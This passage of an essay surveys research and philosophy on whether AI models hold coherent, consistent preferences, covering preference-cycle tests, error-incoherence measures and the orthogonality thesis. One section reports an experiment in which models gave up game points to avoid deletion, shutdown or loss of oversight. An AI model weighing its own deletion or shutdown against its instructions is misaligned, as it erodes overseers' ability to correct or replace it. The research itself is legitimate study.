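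Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each outcome, and GPT-5.5 to check that the seven versions, including the original, ran from worst to best. The model being tested then chose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. It should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. For each original outcome and each of its 30 opponents, this gives a series of seven win rates, ordered from the worst version to the best. The score is the percentage of these 3,000 series in which the win rate never falls.

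The average score across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. For six models, the researchers could compare scores with reasoning off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped in every case but one, and it mattered more than model size. Nano, the smallest GPT-5.4 model, did better with reasoning than the full-sized model did without it. Mini beat the full-sized model both with and without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model that can't use reasoning, scored 60.0%, slightly above the full-sized GPT-5.4's best score.

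When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models have preferences of a sort but don't apply them consistently when the comparison changes, and that earlier work overstated how coherent those preferences are.

However, the test is stricter than a test for cycles. Suppose a model chooses a pay rise over a parrot 95% of the time, but a slightly bigger pay rise over the parrot only 90% of the time. The series fails the test because the rate falls, even though the model still prefers both pay rises to the parrot. A cycle would require the rate to fall from above 50% to below 50%.

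The test is also lenient in one way, because a series passes if the win rate stays the same. If a model always chose the first option, every version would win half the time, since each came first in half the trials, and the model would score 100%. This may be part of why Claude Opus 4.6 did so well. With reasoning on, it had the highest score but also the smallest share of series with a statistically clear trend, 58%. A flat series can be sensible, because someone who would always save a life rather than take money doesn't change their mind when the sum gets bigger. But we can learn little from it about whether the model is keeping track of the improvements.

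Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on outcomes about life and species and 39% on outcomes about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contains more disagreement about freedom. That could be right, but only three of the 100 outcomes were about personal freedom and four about life and species, so a few oddly worded statements could have produced the gap.

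In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) made a consequence worse step by step. They told eight models to maximise their points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 scored that many points. But choosing 3 would also bring a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or a loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In one version, they offered free time as a reward for choosing 2 instead. They tested each model with six kinds of consequence, making 48 combinations, and ran each combination 50 times at every level of severity.

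Only 5 of the 48 combinations met Mikaelson and colleagues' standard for meaningful coherence, which required the model's choices to change substantially as the consequence grew, without ever reversing. Three of the five involved deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, took the three points until the risk of deletion reached 50%, then stopped. Another 17 combinations showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none. The researchers conclude that current AI systems lack unified preference structures.

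The 26 combinations without a trade-off are poor evidence of inconsistency, though. A model that takes three points every time, whatever the penalty, has perfectly consistent preferences and is following its instructions. Claude Opus 4.1 responded sharply to deletion but ignored oversight, restrictions on its capabilities and losses of computing power. It may have had no preference about those. The 46% of combinations that the researchers classed as unstable are better evidence. Most were classed that way because the model's choices moved back and forth as the severity rose, but here too, a shift of a few percentage points could be enough to count as instability.

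More advanced models didn't always make more trade-offs. Gemini 2.5 Pro made at least a weak trade-off with all six kinds of consequence, and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro made none. But GPT-4o also made one with all six, while its successor, GPT-5, did so with only three.

### Do capable models make more erratic mistakes?

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts. Their coding experiment makes the calculation easy to follow. A model writes a program many times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. If p is the share of attempts that pass, then

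error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p).

Error is the sum of squared bias and variance. If the model passes 80% of the time, its error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance. Its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

On a task with a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate p, because dividing p(1 − p) by 1 − p gives p. It therefore goes up whenever the model gets better.

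| Pass rate | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

The online essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* mainly objects that the measure rates an almost perfect model as extremely incoherent if its variance is tiny and its bias even tinier. A rock, or a broken model that gives the same answer to every question, counts as extremely coherent. The essay concludes that a high incoherence score gives us no reason to think that a powerful AI won't pursue goals we dislike.

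Error-incoherence is still informative when there are many tasks, although the objection is right about what it means. Hägele and colleagues calculate it by adding up the variance over all the tasks and dividing by the total error. Suppose two models each pass half of their attempts. One passes each task half the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. The other always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, so its error-incoherence is 0. The difference matters to anyone relying on these models, because rerunning a task could help with the first model but not the second.

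Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Their clearest result is that error-incoherence rises with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it takes. Questions that need more reasoning are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence than those with less, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. A difference in accuracy therefore can't be the only explanation.

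This seems to conflict with the finding of Ajayi and colleagues that reasoning makes models more consistent. But Hägele and colleagues also gave models a larger reasoning budget, which slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So a larger budget may help, while an unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is having trouble with the task.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. The researchers sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. (The multiple-choice experiments use a different formula from the coding ones, so a better model can get a lower score.) On the hardest questions, it stayed about the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions, but on hard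 ones their bias shrank at least as fast as their variance.

A simpler experiment gave a stronger result. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the right place, but a growing share of their remaining error came from variation. The researchers take this as a sign that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. The critical essay argues that the small networks never had a wrong goal. Their bias came from a lack of ability, so the experiment can't show how a highly capable system with a bad goal would behave.

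The essay also criticizes the paper for selective emphasis. By the essay's count, error-incoherence stayed flat or fell as models got larger in most experiments, and the abstract highlighted the exceptions. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. A member of the research team replied that calling the measure "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The original paper used the term "incoherence", and a later version uses "error-incoherence".

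A model can complete longer tasks than its predecessor and still fail more erratically when it does fail. Models could therefore become less coherent in this sense as they improve, though one commenter thought the idea absurd because AI companies are competing to build models that stay on track for longer. An engineer could reduce erratic failures without changing the model by averaging several of its answers. If bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.04, and error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that averaging reduces variance. Averaging is less useful for an agent acting in the world, which often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

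### How all of these results can be true

One hypothetical model could produce most of these results. Suppose it always prefers more money to less, and chooses $100 over a parrot 70% of the time, $200 95% of the time, and $300 90% of the time. Its preferences have no cycles, so it would do well in *Utility Engineering*. It would fail the test of Ajayi and colleagues because it chooses $300 over the parrot less often than it chooses $200. If it also took three points in every round of the game in *Beyond Mimicry*, it would count as making no trade-offs. Error-incoherence wouldn't apply to any of these choices, because none of them has a right answer.

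So these findings don't contradict each other. More capable models have fewer preference cycles, but larger size does little to raise their scores on improved options, and their mistakes on hard questions are no less erratic. The finding about cycles is the most relevant to whether intelligent agents have consistent preferences, because checking for cycles directly tests transitivity.

The link between capability and consistency is still only a correlation. Wang and colleagues found that a model's release date predicted its cycle rate about as well as its intelligence did, with a correlation of −0.69. Newer models are more capable, but their developers have also changed the training data and methods, and any of these changes could have reduced the cycles. For example, training may have made newer models better at reading both options before answering.

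Turning reasoning on and off in the same model comes closer to an experiment, because the model's training stays the same. Ajayi and colleagues found that this improved consistency in five of six models and reduced it in the other, GLM-4.5. This is some evidence that thinking for longer makes a model more consistent, but they also changed the prompt to ask for careful reasoning, which could explain some of the improvement.

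GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the newest models in these studies, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The study by Wasson and colleagues, published in November 2026, used models from early that year or before. Repeating the cycle test from *Utility Engineering* on the latest models might not reveal much, because the largest models of early 2025 already had cycles in fewer than 1% of sets. In a harder test, models would answer each question once, without averaging, and researchers would look for contradictions in larger sets of options.

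## What follows if consistency is written into the definition?

Wang and colleagues could discover a link between capability and consistency only because their capability index excluded preference cycles. Suppose the index had included them, so that a model's intelligence score was its problem-solving score plus its consistency score. Even if those two scores were uncorrelated, with equal variance, intelligence and consistency would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, because consistency would account for half the variance in the total. The definition alone would therefore produce a slightly stronger link than the one they found on questions.

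### From prediction to tautology

If intelligence strictly requires consistency, "intelligent agents have consistent preferences" is true by definition, like "triangles have three sides". Omohundro's prediction could turn out to be false, because a very capable system might keep its contradictory preferences. But under the new definition, a defender of the prediction could reply that such a system isn't intelligent.

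This causes trouble when someone uses the sentence in an argument:

1. Intelligent systems have consistent preferences.
2. AI companies are building highly intelligent systems.
3. So AI companies are building systems with consistent preferences.

The first premise is true by definition only if "intelligent" means both good at solving problems and consistent. But the usual evidence for the second premise, such as models' results in mathematics and programming, shows only that the models are good at solving problems. If "intelligent" means only good at solving problems in both premises, the first premise needs evidence, and if it also means consistent in both, the second needs evidence about the systems' preferences. Either way, evidence is still needed on whether good problem-solvers are consistent.

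Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find the same fault in a well-known argument that AI threatens human survival. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They mark "intelligence" in the first premise with a subscript g, for general intelligence like a human's, and in the second with an i, for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. They think that both premises are true when read this way but that the conclusion doesn't follow. One could reply that a system with enough instrumental skill in enough domains would be hard to control whether or not it had general intelligence. Adding subscripts is a good way to check any argument that moves from "intelligent" to "consistent".

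The best defence of the definition is that every definition makes something trivial. Under Legg and Hutter's, it is trivial that intelligent agents can achieve goals in many environments, and nobody objects to that. The lost prediction can also be restated as "good problem-solvers have consistent preferences". This is right, so the objection isn't decisive. But the definition can still mislead, since people who read that a model is intelligent may assume its preferences are consistent when nobody has tested them. This would matter little if problem-solving ability and consistent preferences nearly always went together, but they were only weakly related among the Dutch adults that Choi and colleagues studied.

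### Can a contradictory goal be a goal?

The second premise in Müller and Cannon's argument is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom himself qualifies both halves of it with "more or less". *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), an online commentary on his book, explains that a complex goal may need a fairly complex mind to hold it. Müller and Cannon take the phrase to cover paradoxes, such as goals that imply reducing one's own intelligence. An agent whose main goal was to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long if it achieved that goal.

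If intelligence includes consistency, the orthogonality thesis needs another exception, because no highly intelligent agent could have cyclic preferences. The online essay *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) objects that Bostrom's exceptions exclude huge regions of possible goals for huge regions of possible intelligence. This exception looks even bigger, because nearly every possible pattern of preferences over ten options contains a cycle.

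But counting patterns is misleading, because each of the ten options still comes first in 362,880 consistent rankings. An agent without cyclic preferences could still want paperclips, or an accurate count of grains of sand, more than anything else. Bostrom uses the thesis to argue that artificial minds could have goals as bizarre as these, so a defender of the definition can accept the exception and keep everything Bostrom's argument needs.

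It may not even be an exception. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Alex Worsnip imagines a philosopher deciding how to spend Saturday. He would rather work on his article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can write it in his pajamas. He would rather volunteer than rewatch a television series, because choosing television over the homeless seems callous. But he would rather watch television than write, because he is tired. He can have all three preferences as long as he compares only two options at a time. If he had all three options clearly in mind and calmly announced the whole cycle, we would think he was joking.

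Worsnip defines a set of attitudes as incoherent if having them partly consists in being disposed to give up at least one when fully aware of them all. On this view, if the philosopher sees the cycle clearly and feels no pressure to change anything, he has three desires that each count for something, rather than three all-things-considered preferences. So an agent can have cyclic preferences without noticing the cycle, but it can't see the cycle clearly, be comfortable with it, and still have those preferences. If that's right, the orthogonality thesis doesn't need an exception for open cycles, because an intelligent agent can't have the contradictory goal that the exception would rule out.

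This view supports including consistency in the definition of intelligence less than it first appears to. If being disposed to repair a cycle is part of having preferences at all, then dull agents have that disposition too, and it can't be what makes brilliant agents more intelligent. Agents may differ in how quickly they notice their cycles, but we would have to investigate whether better problem-solvers notice them sooner, which is a reason not to settle the question by definition.

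Worsnip's test also seems to support only part of expected utility theory. Many people who have followed the argument about Allais's choices keep their preferences, and a graduate can be fully aware of having a preferential gap between law and music without feeling a need to close it. If those reactions are genuine, violating independence or completeness isn't incoherent in Worsnip's sense.

Someone convinced by Temkin's argument that transitivity can fail might calmly defend a cycle too, laying out all three preferences and standing by them. Worsnip discusses the similar case of philosophers who say they believe both a statement and its opposite. He replies that people can be wrong about their own attitudes, and that any theory of what a belief is will imply that some people misdescribe theirs. This is a fair reply, but it means that nobody's testimony could refute the account. Worsnip accepts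 this and regards the account as a way of interpreting what people say and do, so it doesn't predict what we will observe.

He is adapting an idea of Donald Davidson's, one of the three philosophers who invented Mr. S. We work out what people think by assuming their attitudes fit together. If we know Tim intends to drink a beer and we see him walk to the fridge, we infer that he believes there is beer in it. Without that assumption, Tim might just as well believe the fridge is empty and the beer is in the garage. But we don't have to assume all their attitudes fit together. Kimberly Johnston argues in a dissertation that people can have inconsistent beliefs even if interpretation works this way.

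### How the rankings change

A definition of intelligence that includes consistency also has to specify how much consistency counts. The scores below are invented, with a maximum of 100 each for problem-solving and consistency. They compare five cases: a thermostat that always prefers temperatures closer to 20 degrees; a brilliant mathematician who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta, and pasta to soup; a planning program with a consistent set of preferences; the same program with a cyclic set; and an agent that works like a committee, in which each part can veto any change.

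| Agent | Problem-solving | Consistency | Average | Product ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 100 | 50.5 | 1 |
| Mathematician | 99 | 95 | 97 | 94 |
| Planner, consistent preferences | 80 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Planner, cyclic preferences | 80 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| Committee | 80 | 60 | 70 | 48 |

If the definition requires perfect consistency, the thermostat meets that requirement and the mathematician doesn't, which is absurd. Averaging the two scores ranks the mathematician first, but the thermostat still scores slightly higher than the planner with cyclic preferences.

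Multiplying the scores is the best option for a defender of the definition. An agent then gets no credit for consistency alone, and inconsistency removes a share of whatever ability it has. The thermostat comes last, as it should. But the mathematician, whose combined score is 94, now ranks below a colleague who scores 95 on problem-solving and has no preference cycles. The colleague is worse at mathematics and ranks higher only because their preferences about lunch are consistent. A defender could give less weight to contradictions about trivial things, but what counts as trivial depends on the person. A mathematician who cared deeply about food would lose more points for the same contradiction than one who didn't, even if they reasoned equally well.

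The planner is a harder case for the definition. When its preferences change, its score drops from 80 to 16, even though its knowledge, speed and search methods stay the same. By this definition, changing a few lines of its preferences back would make it five times as intelligent without teaching it anything. A defender can reply that intelligence depends on the whole agent, just as safety depends on the whole car and a good engine can't make up for broken steering. This is reasonable if we want to know what the agent will achieve when left to itself, but we often want to know what it could do for someone else, because people mostly give AI systems tasks the systems didn't choose, and for that the reply is a poor answer.

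Suppose a delivery robot chooses routes like a committee, with one part scoring them only for speed and another only for safety. It switches routes only if one score rises and the other doesn't fall. Its current route scores 5 for each. It won't switch to a route that scores 8 for speed and 3 for safety, and it wouldn't switch the other way if it had started on that route. It has a preferential gap between the two, so it violates completeness. But its choices can't form a cycle, because a series of switches that each raise one score without lowering the other can't return it to its starting route.

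The defender can point out that a robot with incomplete preferences may miss improvements. Suppose one change adds 3 to speed and takes 1 from safety, while another takes 1 from speed and adds 3 to safety. The robot rejects both, although together they would add 2 to each. A robot that valued a point of speed and a point of safety equally would accept both. But the first robot could also get the benefit by considering the two changes as a package. To do that, it needs foresight or a way for the part that cares about speed to bargain with the part that cares about safety. Foresight and bargaining both have a better claim to be part of intelligence than completeness does. Giving the robot a fixed exchange rate between speed and safety would also lead it to accept the first change when the second wasn't available. The part that cares about safety would then be worse off, so completing the robot's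 preferences would change what it wants as well as how well it gets it.

### Does consistency matter in itself?

The mathematician's cycle would be a fault, however small, if consistency mattered for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. *Structural Rationality* (2023), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Worsnip and Benjamin Kiesewetter, distinguishes two ways of being rational. People are substantively rational when they respond well to their reasons, for example by believing what their evidence supports, and structurally rational when their attitudes fit together. Cyclic preferences are a common example of structural irrationality.

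Niko Kolodny, in *How Does Coherence Matter?* (2007), argues that coherence has no importance of its own. Any evidence that it will rain is also evidence that it won't stay dry, so people who believe only what their evidence supports won't believe both. Their beliefs will be consistent, but only as a by-product of following the evidence. Kolodny does accept at least one rule about how attitudes should fit together. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Structural Rationality*, he accepts that it is irrational to believe you ought to do something and not intend to do it.

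Preferences pose a harder problem for Kolodny's side than beliefs do, because our reasons often allow more than one preference. Nothing seems wrong with preferring soup to salad, or salad to pasta, or pasta to soup. If there is a fault, it must be in the combination. The encyclopedia describes a similar problem with intentions. Suppose you have good enough reasons to go to the supermarket and good enough reasons to stay at home, and you know you can't get there without your bike. It would be reasonable to intend to go, or to have no intention of getting on your bike, but it seems irrational to combine the two.

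Kiesewetter agrees with Kolodny that there is no reason to avoid incoherence as such, according to a review of his book *The Normativity of Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But he thinks that incoherent people are always irrational, so he looks for some other reason that they ignore. In the supermarket case, that reason is that keeping an intention you won't carry out may waste resources. Omohundro makes a similar complaint about the traveller who drives in circles. The risk of waste would count against the mathematician in a restaurant that charged for every change of order, but hardly at all at home.

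Kolodny also argues that we don't think about coherence when we make up our minds. When deciding whether it will rain, we consider the clouds and the forecast, not whether believing in rain would make us coherent. Daoust (2023) describes Worsnip's reply that coherence affects how we set up the question. We treat incoherent combinations as off limits and choose among the rest. Someone deciding how they feel about the mathematician's three dishes would consider only the six possible rankings and choose among them by taste, without thinking about coherence again.

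The philosopher Jonathan Way (2022) suggests a simpler explanation in his review of Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together* (2021). Someone considering a conference in Auckland doesn't think about attending without flying, because it can't be done. They are responding to a fact about travel, so the explanation needn't involve coherence. Way admits that it isn't clear how far this explanation extends, and it seems to work less well for preferences. No fact about the food prevents someone from preferring soup to salad, salad to pasta, and pasta to soup. If people exclude such cycles before they start to choose, Worsnip's explanation is better here.

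Neither Kolodny's view nor Worsnip's gives much support to putting consistency in the definition of intelligence. If Kolodny is right, adding consistency to a definition that already includes good reasoning would count the same thing twice. If Worsnip is right, consistency is a separate standard, but one of rationality, which Stanovich distinguishes from intelligence. Worsnip also thinks we can criticise people for falling short of a standard even if they had no reason to meet it, as when we call someone unfunny. Way replies that calling a eulogy unfunny needn't be a criticism, because there may have been no reason to try to be funny. By the same reasoning, calling someone's tastes in food cyclic needn't be a criticism of their mind.

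A more demanding kind of coherence seems to have more to do with intelligence. In *Coherence*, Worsnip points out that we can recognise a preference cycle from its form alone, without knowing what the options are. But we need to know something about cats and mud to see why the belief that a cat has muddy paws fits better with the belief that it has been outside than with the belief that it hasn't. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that attitudes need more than the absence of conflict to be coherent, since random, unrelated attitudes don't conflict either. An agent that ranks everything alphabetically has no preference cycles, but none of its preferences supports any other. The axioms of expected utility theory wouldn't distinguish this agent from one whose preferences made sense together.

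### Values that depend on context

The online essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* questions whether intelligent minds have the kind of preferences that a definition based on expected utility would require. It calls a system strongly coherent if its ultimate goals never change and its decisions come close to maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. According to the essay, no human or other animal is strongly coherent. Their values are "contextual influences on decision making", which have more effect in some situations than in others. The essay draws on shard theory, which proposes that values are learned as rewards strengthen particular influences on a creature's decisions, and that the creature never combines these influences into one overall goal. For example, evolution selected mammals for leaving descendants, but they came to value play,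 friendship and love for their own sake.

Values like these need not violate the axioms if the context counts as part of the outcome, but they can still cause waste. Suppose a worker wants to work on Saturday whenever they are at the office but wants the day off whenever they are at home. If each change to the rota costs $20, they can pay $40 and end up with the rota they started with.

The essay quotes one of shard theory's proposers, who calls utility a measuring stick that helps an agent make sensible plans in certain situations. The worker could value a free Saturday at $150 for the rota without putting a price on friendship. A commenter builds on this to take a middle position, arguing that agents will tend to remove the contradictions they notice among things they care about. But they won't want to become utility maximisers in every part of life, because that would go against preferences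 they already have. The essay makes the same point by asking critics whether they would take a pill that turned them into utility maximisers.

If this is right, a definition of intelligence that required strong coherence would exclude every intelligent creature we know of. A defender of the definition could reply that it describes an ideal, which people approach to different degrees. But such an ideal is useful only if agents closer to it tend to be more capable, and the essay denies that they are.

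The essay's author calls it low-confidence speculation, and critics have raised some strong objections. One critic argues that agents with context-dependent values could build a machine that maximises a fixed utility function without changing themselves. The author replies that people don't know how to design sophisticated intelligent systems directly and can only find them through a search process such as training, which in the author's view doesn't produce maximisers. The critic answers that an engineer could always put a capable mind inside a loop that evaluates plans against a fixed goal. This would be inefficient, and for most goals a very bad idea, but it could work. If so, a highly capable agent could be strongly coherent even if training never produced one by itself.

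Another commenter thinks how coherent today's models are depends on what sort of utility function we allow. A model trained only to predict text isn't strongly coherent if the function has to be simple and focused on one goal, but it may be quite coherent if the function can be as broad as its training, because what it does in one context doesn't interfere with what it does in another. The commenter expects further training with reinforcement learning to make models more focused, but isn't sure it will stop them from working against themselves.
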